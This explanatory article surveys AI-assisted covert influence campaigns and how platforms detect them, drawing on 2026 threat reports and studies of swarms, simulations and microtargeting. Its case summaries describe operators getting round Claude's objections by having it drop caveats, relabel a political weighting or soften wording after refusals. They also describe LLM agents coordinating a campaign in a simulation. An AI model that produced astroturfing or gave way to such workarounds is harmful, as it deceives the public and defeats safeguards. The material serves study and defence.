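# Covert persuasion campaigns that use AI to mobilise people, and how platforms detect them

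## What a covert persuasion campaign is

A covert persuasion campaign is an organised attempt to sway what people think or do, run by someone who hides their part in it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report from the company that makes the AI model Claude, describes a small one. A single user, apparently in Kenya, had Claude write posts for the social network X (formerly Twitter) in batches of 50, and told it to make them look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. Many of the posts praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a planned rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition coalition was breaking up ahead of the 2027 general election. The user also used the same template for retail brands. Anthropic concluded that the posts never reached a real audience, and it could not say exactly which organisation was responsible.

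Investigators call such a campaign an influence operation, meaning an organised attempt to shape opinion or events while hiding who is behind it or what they want. The operator is the person or group that runs it, and may be working for a paying client. The Kenyan operator was astroturfing, which means making organised messages look like spontaneous support from ordinary people. Many operators speak through personas, which are invented identities with a name, a picture and a history. Anthropic traced about 70 sham news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency, and found that the journalists who signed the articles did not exist.

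Claude is a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and can write, translate and hold conversations. An LLM with tools and memory becomes an AI agent, which can carry out a series of steps with little supervision. The Kenyan operator had to go back to Claude for each batch of posts. People whom Anthropic linked to an Iranian exile movement, the People's Mojahedin (MEK), instead shared an agent that kept producing material without a person directing each session. Its memory files held banned words, approved sources and rules for managing accounts.

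Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is a narrower term that comes from the rules of Facebook (now Meta). The company first used it on 31 July 2018, when *Removing Bad Actors on Facebook* (Meta, 2018) announced the removal of 32 Pages and accounts connected to protests planned in Washington. It published a definition a few months later. *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting* (François and douek, 2021) summarises that definition as several Pages or people acting together while deceiving others about who they are or what they are doing. An influence operation need not involve this behaviour. In the Central African Republic, for example, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to prepare material for an FM radio station, which needs no fake accounts.

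### Why platforms judge behaviour

Facebook's definition does not depend on whether a message is true. Gleicher (2019), in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, explained that most of what these campaigns share is not provably false, and would be acceptable political speech if genuine users had posted it. The offence is the deceit around the message, such as using fake accounts to make an organisation look more popular or trustworthy than it is. *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* (2021), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, reports a practical difficulty that Facebook described that year. Operators reuse real people's posts to build an audience, and real people unwittingly repost memes that operators made, so a moderator looking at a single post often cannot tell whether it belongs to a campaign.

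In *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (2019), Camille François, then at the investigations firm Graphika, separates three things that can make a campaign deceptive. Much of the field has since adopted this scheme. Actors are the people who knowingly run the campaign and conceal their identity and intent. Behaviour means the techniques, from automated accounts to paid commenters, that make a few people look like many. Content is the message itself. It is the only part every user can see, and François suspects that this is why regulators have concentrated on it.

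One of her examples has all three. On 11 September 2014, a set of Twitter accounts spread news of a chemical accident and toxic fumes in St Mary Parish, Louisiana, along with videos and warnings to take shelter. Officials soon recognised the content as a hoax. The behaviour became clear later, when it emerged that the accounts had acted together to imitate a local panic. The platforms and the US government took some years longer to confirm that the actor was the Internet Research Agency, a "troll farm" in St Petersburg whose staff posted under false identities. A false report of an explosion is easy to check, but a complaint about electricity prices or a minister's character usually is not. Identifying the actor can take years. Behaviour, however, leaves traces in a platform's own records while the campaign is still running.

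In a Slate essay excerpted in the Berkman Klein Center's *What Does “Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior” Actually Mean?* (2020), the legal scholar evelyn douek objected that the test involves a value judgement, because coordination and authenticity are matters of degree and someone has to decide where they begin. Companies have made that decision differently. Twitter's public archive of information operations included only campaigns that the company could reliably attribute to a state, so its test was who ran the campaign. Google never published a precise definition.

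Meta has also changed its own rule, an earlier version of which required that operators "primarily seek to manipulate public debate". The current text of Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* drops that condition and requires that false identities be central to the operation and that operators use methods to evade detection or appear authentic. On a Meta service, the old wording would have separated the Kenyan operator's political posts from the retail work, a distinction the new wording doesn't make.

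### Where the line falls

Plenty of honest political activity is also coordinated, one-sided and even anonymous. *Beyond Disinformation* (Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a fourth question to those about content, actors and coordination: does the activity lack the disclosure that would let users put it in context? A charity that asks its members in its own name to post on a given day passes this test, as do an advertisement that names its sponsor and an obvious parody account. Anonymity alone does not fail it, because a dissident who withholds a name under a dictatorship hides an identity but does not claim a false one the way a persona does. François argues that a ban on anonymous accounts would silence vulnerable people and do little to stop a well-funded intelligence service.

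Paid influencers are harder to classify. They post under their real names but may not disclose that they are paid. If the client stays hidden, the posts are part of an influence operation in the sense used here, but they would often fall outside Meta's rule because no identity is false. The arrangement is common in Kenya, where, according to Anthropic, agencies pay local influencers to manipulate narratives.

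After a divisive event, thousands of strangers may post the same thing within minutes, and their timestamps can make them look like a coordinated network. *Disinformation as Collaborative Work* (Starbird, Arif and Wilson, 2019) describes telling orchestrated operations from organic crowd behaviour as a persistent challenge for researchers and platforms. The task is hard partly because operators join real crowds, and people in those crowds share the operators' material.

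Real supporters also organise. In September 2020 Twitter and Facebook acted against accounts associated with Turning Point Action, an affiliate of the American conservative youth organisation Turning Point USA, after the Washington Post reported that their comments on news posts were part of a coordinated effort. McGregor (2020), in *What Even Is 'Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior' on Platforms?*, pointed out that campaigns routinely enlist supporters for coordinated posting. Facebook later said that a marketing firm had recruited teenagers to pose as unaffiliated voters. By that account, the effort was illegitimate because the teenagers hid whom they were working for. If they had been open about it, posting the same comments would have been ordinary campaign work.

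A rule against deceit can miss harmful campaigns run by real people. CJR describes a leaked internal report on "Stop the Steal", the movement against the 2020 US election result, in which Facebook staff concluded that the focus on fake accounts had kept the company from acting against real people who were plotting an insurrection. Robertson reported in *Facebook will treat coordinated rule breakers using real accounts like troll farms* that in 2021 Facebook began to extend its methods against fake accounts to groups of genuine accounts that break its other rules together. That policy addresses harm and has little to do with covertness.

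### Who runs campaigns, and in what stages

Governments are the best-known operators, but companies and individuals also run these campaigns. One of the nine cases Anthropic published in September 2026 was a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood that used about 300 fake influencer accounts. Anthropic linked it with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. In another case, a former editor-in-chief of the Russian state outlet Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn Moldovan news and opposition posts into articles for Russian state media. An Istanbul technology company, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, sold access to a platform with about a thousand fake accounts aimed at Malaysian voters. A lone operator in rural Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to fabricate news in favour of the Awami League, which was out of power. Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or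 funded the work. The MEK case involved an exile movement.

These types overlap, often by design. Two Russian firms, the Social Design Agency and Structura, run the state-backed operation Doppelgänger, according to *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), a report by the commercial investigator Alethea. Hiring a firm gives the client deniability. LKM's sites changed political sides depending on who was paying, and Anthropic could not confirm who the customers were.

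Covert persuasion campaigns go through similar stages, whoever runs them. In production, the first stage, operators create the messages and the personas or outlets that will carry them. In targeting, they choose an audience and fit the messages to it. Some operators go on to recruitment, where they try to get real people to act. This is called mobilisation, to distinguish it from changing minds. People who help without knowing who is behind the campaign are unwitting participants. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) describes a Russian operation aimed at Latin America, which OpenAI exposed in October 2026, in which operatives tricked schools into holding events that could serve as anti-Ukrainian propaganda.

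A campaign can be detected at any of these points. AI companies sometimes see a campaign while its operator is still building it, and social platforms usually see it once its posts are circulating. The effects of these campaigns are the least understood part. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but treats their influence on public opinion as an open question.

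### The Breakout Scale

Investigators usually report how far a campaign has spread, because its effect is hard to observe. Their standard tool is the six-category scale that Ben Nimmo proposed in *The Breakout Scale* (2020). An analyst can assign a category from public evidence as soon as an operation is discovered. Anthropic rated eight of its nine cases on this scale and put none above Category Four.

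| Category | What the analyst must observe | Example from Anthropic's 2026 cases |
|---|---|---|
| One | The material stays in one community on one platform | The Kenyan posts |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform | LKM's news sites and their X accounts |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Pro-Awami League videos on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok |
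| Four | Mainstream media amplify the material outside social media | Broadcasts on Radio Lengo Songo in the Central African Republic |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it | None |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | None |

A campaign's rating usually rises because someone outside the campaign spreads its claims. If a national newspaper had repeated the Kenyan claim that the opposition was collapsing, the operation would have gone from One to Four in a day, and a presidential candidate quoting it would have raised it to Five. A higher rating requires evidence, however. The operator in the UAE case ghost-wrote testimony for two speakers at the UN Human Rights Council, but Anthropic left the rating at Three because it could not confirm broad public attention or any effect on policy.

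The ratings are an imperfect guide to how well an operation attracted an audience. Nimmo's Category Three requires an operation to spread to several communities, but Anthropic gave that rating to the Bangladeshi operation despite finding no evidence of a wider audience beyond the channels that carried the videos. Another operation was rated Four because of Radio Lengo Songo, but the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had founded and funded the station, so part of the operation's reach came from owning it. A call for violence is enough for a Six, however few people read it.

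More fundamentally, the Breakout Scale does not measure persuasion. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* explains that the scale appeals to analysts because they can use it without measuring whether the people targeted changed their behaviour. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that measures like this are only intermediate, and that an effect is a change in behaviour compared with what would probably have happened without the campaign.

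Spread can also be the wrong measure for operations that work through relationships, community membership or one-to-one conversations with an AI, according to *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*. In the MEK operation, for example, the operators had Claude imitate a real activist on Telegram and hold live political conversations with his contacts. Anthropic rated the operation Two, but that rating gives almost no information about how the conversations affected the people in them.

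### From paid commenters to AI agents

The early campaigns relied on human labour. *Proposed Changes to AMITT*, a draft revision of a catalogue of influence techniques, lists paid or volunteer groups that push state propaganda, and cites the Diba expedition of 2016, in which Chinese nationalists flooded Taiwanese Facebook pages with comments. The Internet Research Agency paid salaries for such work, and its campaign around the 2016 US presidential election included rallies that real Americans attended. François and douek found that before that election the platforms generally had no clear policy against such operations and no team formally in charge of stopping them. The platforms disclosed what they knew piecemeal and under political pressure. Facebook published a white paper in April 2017, and in January 2018 Twitter notified about 1.4 million people who might have engaged with the agency's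 accounts. By May 2021 Facebook had counted more than 150 campaigns in more than 50 countries.

LLMs then took over much of the writing. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, reviews two and a half years of reports on misuse of its models. Anthropic's first threat report covered a single commercial network, while its latest covers nine operations. AI agents have also begun to run accounts. *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026) relays a New York Times report that groups linked to Iran, China and Israel used agents to create accounts, post and coordinate with limited human input. Cruder methods persist. Alethea estimates that over three days in October 2026, more than 1,000 Doppelgänger accounts pushed the posts of some 50 personas into other people's conversations about 150,000 times. The posts drew little authentic engagement.

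## How AI produces the messages and the fake people behind them

To make a debate look full of independent voices, an operator has to choose a message, find or invent material, fit it to an audience, give it an author, publish it and make it look popular. This once took a large staff. At its peak around the 2016 US election, a team of about 400 people at the Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 items a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. LLMs can now do much of this work. Every covert network in Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* used generative AI in some form, from profile photos to automatic production of text, images and video.

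### The production line

LKM Company, the French agency with about 70 invented news sites, used AI at several of these steps. It worked from standing instructions, which an operator writes once and reuses with every request. Anthropic found that LKM's instructions made Claude return each article in a fixed, machine-readable format, which allowed software to publish it automatically. Each article also had to meet exact character limits and include three or four internal links. LKM designed the articles to raise its sites in search rankings.

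Standing instructions can also contain a political programme. The UAE operator ran Claude as a persona called "Deadshot", and a doctrine file told it in hundreds of sessions to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood worldwide. In the MEK operation, one user loaded the movement's founding doctrine into the shared agent's memory for others to reuse. Anthropic points out that this kind of central setup lets people produce material for the same campaign without coordinating or even knowing one another.

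The next step is to find source material. LKM had Claude write some articles from scratch and rewrite others from real journalists' work, which gave the sites a steady supply of current news. State institutions can use their own material. An Iranian group in Mashhad started with the security services' public reports, which dozens of activists repackaged under personas with no visible link to those services.

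Claude then adapted the material to its readers. It rewrote the same LKM story with opposite political slants for different audiences, and added politics to stories that had none. It also moved stories to unrelated countries without their original context. The sites published in about 20 languages. Operators also use this step to remove expressions of doubt and traces of where the material came from. In a Russian state-media case, Claude flagged some claims as unverified, and the operator told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed.

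LKM's journalists were invented, and many of the accounts that commented on their articles had AI-generated faces. Meta now often finds what it calls "full-stack synthetic personas", for which AI generates the profile photo, videos of the same fake person, and a supporting biography or research articles. One Russian network, aimed at Armenia's 2026 election, included "Ani", a 25-year-old who supposedly divided her time between Berlin and Yerevan. The network's videos matched its generated profile photos, which would previously have taken a lot of manual work. Other operators still use photos of real people. An Iranian network aimed at African audiences made polished graphics with AI, but its profile pictures showed real local people with activist symbols laid over them. Another group of Iran-based accounts posed as everyday Americans, according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation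 targeting politicians, journalists* (2026).

LKM ran all its sites from a single technical setup, so it could publish on all of them at once. It once published nearly identical articles within three minutes of one another, which helped investigators recognise the network. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other accounts commented on the stories to make them look popular.

Anthropic does not say that Claude wrote those comments, but Meta found a network in Israel whose fake accounts used an AI model to write theirs automatically. The comments were tailored to each post on the network's main pages and were meant to make the posts look popular and reach more people. The operators called the method "Mother-Child". Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts, and concluded that the network probably worked for several paying clients.

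LKM published at least 8,913 articles. Only 318 of them, under 4 per cent, dealt with the Democratic Republic of Congo, yet the Congolese page was for a time the most popular in the network. Anthropic suspects that one or more customers had a stake in the conflict between Congo and Rwanda. If so, most of the articles may have been published to make the sites look like real newsrooms, and the total gives little idea of what the clients were paying for.

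### Bangladesh and Kenya

The lone operator in Bangladesh automated even more of the work. A custom program repeatedly asked Claude for packages in the same format, each with 15 headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts, or about 100 packages. Claude could not make images, so the prompts probably went to other AI models. The operator turned the results into audio and video, and a second program queued the videos on YouTube at least a month ahead.

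LKM often altered real news, but these stories were entirely invented. They accused the Awami League's opponents of being foreign agents or of wanting Taliban-style government. The operator asked for a "hot and aggressive" tone and for language simple enough for rural supporters who could barely read. An internal message from the operator said that "no one knows the news is fake". Inventing the events made it less of a problem that a video queued a month ahead cannot respond to the day's news.

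In Kenya, the operator relied on AI much less. People decided on the political message, and often drafted the posts, before using Claude. Claude then turned a topic, talking points and hashtags into 50 posts of the right length, or made existing drafts sound more human. In several sessions it packaged the posts with a button that copied the whole batch, which suggests that someone then pasted them into accounts by hand. In one promotion for a retail brand, every fifth post included a link.

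The Kenyan operator mainly gained volume and variety. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes the older "CopyPasta" method, in which many accounts repeat one human-written message. CopyPasta exploits the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to find a statement more believable after seeing it several times. Fifty AI paraphrases keep the repetition but avoid the identical wording that exposes a copied message.

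### What people still decided

In all three operations, people chose whom to promote and whom to attack. The same was true in the Central African Republic, where the Russian-speaking operator supplied the topics and talking points for the radio material. Anthropic infers from the reused templates that most of the planning there happened before anyone wrote a prompt. In the MEK operation, a committee approved material and correctors passed drafts up to managers. The Russian state outlets already had human editors and used Claude as a sub-editor.

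Operators also use AI for planning and management. Iranian state institutions had Claude draft campaign plans, doctrine manuals and systems of personas, work that would otherwise need a staffed office. In the Central African Republic, the operator used Claude to write employment contracts that required loyalty to the president and to Russia. The operator also had staff articles scored and asked Claude which employees to keep or dismiss. When Claude objected to the political weighting in the scores, the operator gave the weighting a neutral label and continued.

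Anthropic sees only the work that passes through its own models, so it has to infer what people did elsewhere. It also chose these cases because they were notable or new. They are good evidence of what operators can do with an LLM in 2026, but weak evidence of how a typical operator divides the work.

### The International Burke Institute

AI does not have to write a campaign's main product. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be a community of experts based in Israel. Its website listed eminent scholars such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. The institute published research articles there, as well as a "sovereignty index" that it used to praise Russia and disparage Western countries.

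Almost none of this came from ChatGPT. The operators, who were very likely in Russia, mainly used it to advertise the institute. It wrote posts for X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram, some for accounts with the institute's logo and others for supposedly ordinary users. It also wrote replies to real Substack authors, usually asking them to follow the institute. The operators told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian speakers. One of them also had it make logos for a dozen Telegram channels.

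OpenAI checked 36 research articles linked to the listed experts and found that 34 were stolen copies of work published elsewhere. An article on migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. Other texts seem to be machine translations of drafts by a Slavic speaker. One calls Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", leaving the Russian word for traffic light untranslated.

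The institute also used the names of living people to appear credible. Brandt reports in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that it listed at least three current and former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, the American think tank where Brandt works. None of them had heard of the institute. UNICEF denied being a partner, and the institute did not address that denial in a statement disputing press coverage.

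The summary above Brandt's article describes ChatGPT as the tool that built the institute, which is more than OpenAI found. Other AI tools may have done more than ChatGPT. Meta removed a related network after OpenAI shared information. It found short videos in which AI-generated analysts, investigative journalists and former officials spoke to the camera. The operators had also posted fake papers by made-up authors on real academic hosting sites. OpenAI found signs that a few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, but could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

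The campaign's posts drew few views, but the campaign had created an institution that could lend authority to later messages. AI made it easy to invent staff and admirers for that institution.

### Quantity, quality and cost

None of these cases shows what the operators would have produced without AI. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) came closer by studying a single outlet before and after it adopted an LLM. The outlet, DC Weekly, posed as an American news site but belonged to a Russian operation. Until September 2023 it copied stories almost word for word, mostly from the hyperpartisan site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. From 20 September the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and images still matched stories published elsewhere. Some articles also contained leftover notes from the model, one of which named OpenAI's GPT-3.

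The researchers analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023 and found that DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many a day after the switch. They chose a cautious baseline, because the site had slowed down in the two months before the switch and comparing with those months would have exaggerated the rise. They could not rule out that something else inside the operation had changed at the same time. The operation also used AI to help select stories, by scoring them for importance.

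The range of subjects seems to have widened as well. Wack and colleagues used a statistical model that describes each article as a mixture of 28 topics, and calculated the entropy of the mixture:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. Entropy is zero when an article has only one topic, and rises as the article spreads more evenly over several. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This average measures how mixed each article is, not how many topics the whole site covers, so the rise is weaker evidence of a broader outlet than it seems. A site with 28 single-topic articles, each on a different topic, would score zero.

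The change in sources and subjects is better evidence. Using AI to translate and add the desired slant, DC Weekly could draw on Fox News and several Russian state outlets. A separate classifier scored each article from 0 to 1 for whether it mentioned guns or crime. From June to October, the average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime. Both increases remained after the researchers allowed for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel. The researchers could not tell whether the operators had wanted this new mix or it was a side effect of using AI.

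To test quality, the researchers showed American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from each period, and analysed 880 responses. Reading an article from either period made people agree more with its main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the website about equally credible. The site therefore increased its output without a clear loss of quality. But the older articles were copied from other outlets, so the experiment compares AI rewriting with plagiarism, not with original writing by a skilled propagandist.

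AI may not have written the stories that mattered most. DC Weekly helped spread more than a dozen elaborate false stories, including a claim that President Zelenskyy of Ukraine had bought luxury yachts. Wack and colleagues think the constant flow of rewritten news served mainly to make the site look genuine.

There is less evidence on cost. Wack and colleagues did not know what the operators spent. C. Shawn Eib, head of investigations at Alethea, said in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that generative AI had lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to sell influence services. His informed judgement fits the Bangladeshi case, in which one person did the work of a small newsroom. But comparisons with the 400 employees of the Internet Research Agency probably overstate the saving, because operators could already publish in high volume cheaply by copying.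 DC Weekly averaged about 650 articles a week over the eight months of the study, and for most of that time it copied them. AI made it cheap to produce large amounts of new text with the slant and language an operator wanted.

### From production lines to swarms

In most of these operations, an LLM carried out a fixed routine. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in the journal Science, warn of campaigns that would run themselves to a much greater degree. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five capabilities. The cases that Anthropic and Meta published later in 2026 contain parts of this:

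| Capability in the definition | Closest published case | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps lasting identities and memory | The MEK's shared agent, with its long-term memory files | The files held instructions and doctrine, with no mention of a history for each persona |
| Pursues a shared goal while varying tone and content | LKM's versions of one story for different audiences | A fixed pipeline produced the variations |
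| Adapts in real time to engagement, the platform and people's responses | The Israeli network's automated comments, and the MEK's live Telegram conversations | No sign that the accounts learned from what drew engagement |
| Works with minimal human oversight | The Bangladeshi pipeline | It repeated the same kind of batch each time |
| Can operate across platforms | Most of the networks | Nothing |

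The MEK operation comes closest to meeting the full definition, but a committee still approved its material. The agent-run accounts that the New York Times reported suggest some operators have since moved closer to it.

The main danger that Schroeder and colleagues see in swarms is synthetic consensus, which Schroeder describes in UBC's *Swarms of coordinated AI bots can flood online communities and threaten democracy* (2026) as "the illusion that 'everyone agrees,' engineered at scale". People partly judge a claim by how many others accept it, which is often sensible because agreement among people who reached the same view independently is some evidence that the view is right. Agreement among a thousand accounts controlled by one operator is no evidence, but a reader cannot tell the difference. A swarm could also plant the same idea in communities that usually disagree, each time in the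 local style, so that it seems to have support across political divides.

Much of this is a forecast, as the article acknowledges. It describes its accounts of how swarms could harm democracy as "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms rank posts, sell advertising and moderate. The cases it treats as documented are deepfakes in the 2024 elections in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, fabricated news outlets, and pro-Kremlin sites that seem to publish mainly so that AI models will absorb their text. The predictions include thousands of personas under one operator, millions of small experiments to find the most effective wording, and groups of agents that develop their own norms. An earlier draft, *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2025), called swarms "an imminent development" and predicted that human operators would keep steering them in the near term.

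### A simulated campaign

Researchers can study a swarm by simulating one. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, simulated a small version of X with 50 agents, all running Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were campaigners who had to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Half of these users leaned towards the campaign's views and half leaned against them.

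The researchers varied what information the campaign agents had and how they coordinated. In one version, the researchers gave the agents only the goal. In another, they also told them which agents were their teammates. In the most organised version, the agents used a private channel every five rounds to review their posts' results and propose tactics, which a separate agent condensed into a shared plan. Each version ran three times, for 50 rounds.

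| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Shared planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaigners' re-shares that went to one another | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Density of links among campaigners (1 means every possible link exists) | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Similarity of campaigners' posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in the posts campaigners re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Average re-shares by ordinary users per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

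Orlando and colleagues emphasise that AI agents coordinated nearly as much when they simply knew who their teammates were as when they planned together. One agent explained that it re-shared a post because this supported a teammate's message. The campaign's reach among ordinary users also grew, but these users did not comment more, and the audience did not become more diverse.

Even with only a common goal and no list of allies, campaigners sent 82 per cent of their re-shares to one another. The extra effect of knowing teammates is harder to interpret than the paper suggests. According to its main text, the agents received no explicit guidelines for coordination, but an appendix shows that the instructions for the version with known teammates included some. The improvement may therefore come partly from being told to cooperate. The smaller differences are also uncertain, because each version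 was run only three times.

A simulation like this can show that ordinary LLM agents with a goal are able to support one another without an operator directing each post. It cannot show how real people would react, because the same model, Llama, played both the campaigners and their audience. More than 80 per cent of the sympathetic simulated users adopted the hashtag after seeing it in at most ten campaign posts, but people may respond differently. Real platforms also have far more users and competing material, and moderators who remove accounts.

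Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to escape detection by varying what they write and when they post, but the campaigning agents in Orlando's simulation grew more alike as they became better organised. Their posts scored around 0.9 for similarity, against about 0.62 for ordinary users, and they overlapped about three times as much in what they re-shared. Unlike a real operator, the agents had little reason to vary their behaviour, because nothing in the simulation penalised accounts for acting alike.

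## How messages are aimed at particular audiences

An operator who can get fifty versions of a message in a minute still has to decide who sees each one. Microtargeting means sending different messages to different people based on data about them. The operator collects data about a population, divides people into groups and infers what moves each group. The operator then tailors a message to each group, measures the response and uses it to adjust the next message.

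According to *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), two steps used to slow down personalised persuasion: working out someone's psychological profile and writing a message to suit it. Algorithms had already made the first step easier by estimating people's traits from their Facebook likes, posts and card spending. LLMs now do the writing and help with the profiling. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a review of research from 2019 to 2024, reports that LLMs can deduce sensitive attributes from pseudonymous posts. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) extends this finding to political views.

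AI helps less with measuring whether messages work. A company that advertises widgets soon learns whether people bought them, but a political campaign seldom gets reliable information about attitudes or votes, as David Rand of MIT explains in MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. Without that information, an operator has little basis for adjusting its messages.

### The Malaysian platform

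The Istanbul company BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri used Claude to build a system that profiled voters in each of Malaysia's 222 parliamentary constituencies, with a focus on race, religion and royalty, the country's most sensitive political subjects. The company presented it as a tool against disinformation, but the system's own documentation advertised a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem". Anthropic found that the operators had loaded it with census figures, electoral data and millions of voter records.

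Data of this kind can suggest where a subject will matter. If a constituency is religiously mixed and its last election was close, a message about religion may have more effect there than elsewhere. But the data can't show what any particular resident thinks about religion.

The platform ran more than 1,000 fake X accounts, which behaved like ordinary accounts for a while before the operators used them. It also ran a news site, Malaysia Pulse, whose domain dates from May 2026. The site copied real Malaysian reporting, used Claude to rewrite it several times and published it under invented bylines. It republished articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets, including Sputnik and Xinhua, without crediting them. The operators also produced sham intelligence dossiers on an opposition politician and on civil-society groups. Claude could find nothing to corroborate the allegations and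 refused some requests, but the operators kept negotiating milder wording.

An operator can use a constituency profile to decide what to say, but the profile doesn't ensure that the right people see the message. An ordinary post on X isn't shown only to voters in one constituency, so the platform's data on constituencies may have been much more precise than its delivery of messages to them.

The figures for the operation's results are even less reliable. The operators had Claude build dashboards that counted the likes and views their fake accounts generated for each target. The dashboard for a senior government official's account showed figures in the millions. But users could set how many artificial views a target should receive, and one requested a million for the prime minister's account. That request is not evidence that the prime minister knew about it. The dashboard was therefore largely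 counting the platform's own activity, and Anthropic could not verify those counts. Anthropic rated the operation Two on the Breakout Scale and found no sign that the material had reached real communities. The operators also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, but Anthropic found no evidence that they got one.

### Place, group, personality and conversation

Targeting by place, as in Malaysia, is the simplest kind because census and election data are already divided by area. Its weakness is that neighbours often disagree.

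Campaigns that target by group choose people by something they share, wherever they live. The Bangladeshi operator, for example, made videos for rural Awami League supporters. Iranian state institutions adapted security bulletins into six languages and planned to cover 20. The MEK operation sorted people inside Iran by traits such as age, occupation and political alignment.

Targeting by inferred personality tries to use differences between people that such categories miss. Most of this research uses the "Big Five" traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The method became notorious through Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that used Facebook data to aim political advertising in 2016. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, think the firm most likely exaggerated its success. But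 they have little doubt that personality can be inferred from such data, and cite research in which 300 Facebook likes predicted a person's traits better than the person's spouse could. Perla, Maran and colleagues (2026), in *The (In)effectiveness of psychological targeting*, the first meta-analysis of the practice, note that its power had often been claimed but never comprehensively assessed.

In a live conversation, the operator doesn't need a profile beforehand because the other person reveals the relevant information as they talk. The operator can learn about them, tailor an argument and see how they respond, all within a few minutes. The MEK's Telegram conversations under a real activist's name are the clearest published case. This kind of targeting used to need one skilled person for every one or two conversations, but an LLM removes that limit.

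### Earlier experiments on tailored messages

Tailoring takes data and effort, so it is only worthwhile if a tailored message persuades people more than a good general one. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) tested this with video ads about two American policy proposals, a citizenship bill and universal basic income. MIT News describes two phases. In the first, more than 23,000 people either watched one of many ads or read only basic information about the policy. The researchers used the results to train a model that predicted which ad would work best on whom. In the second, more than 5,000 new people saw the ad the model picked for them, the ad that had done best overall, a random ad, or only the basic information.

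The targeted ads could be 70 per cent more effective than the best single ad, so if the best single ad moved opinion by one point, the targeted ads would move it by 1.7. Targeting by a single characteristic, such as party affiliation, produced the whole advantage, and using up to four added nothing. The benefit differed considerably between the two policies and was smaller still in a second experiment on a less common kind of campaign.

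The model in that experiment chose among ready-made ads. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write a new message for each person. The 8,587 participants in the United States first answered questions about themselves. A control group then read nothing, and everyone else read about 200 words in favour of one of four policy positions. GPT-4 received between one and nine true facts about some readers, such as their age, religion, occupation or party. For others, it received false facts or none.

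The general messages raised support by 6.20 percentage points over the control group, and the correctly tailored ones by 4.83. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.226), so the study found no advantage for tailoring. On two of the four issues, sanctions on China and support for NATO, the general message was significantly better. Giving GPT-4 more facts did not help either. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have misjudged what particular groups believe, or written to a stereotype of them. Alternatively, the best arguments for these policies may work on most people.

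In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, a later response to two researchers from the Matz paper, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed that their result does not show that AI tailoring cannot work. They had tested one model with one style of prompt, and they expected other experiments to find advantages to tailoring.

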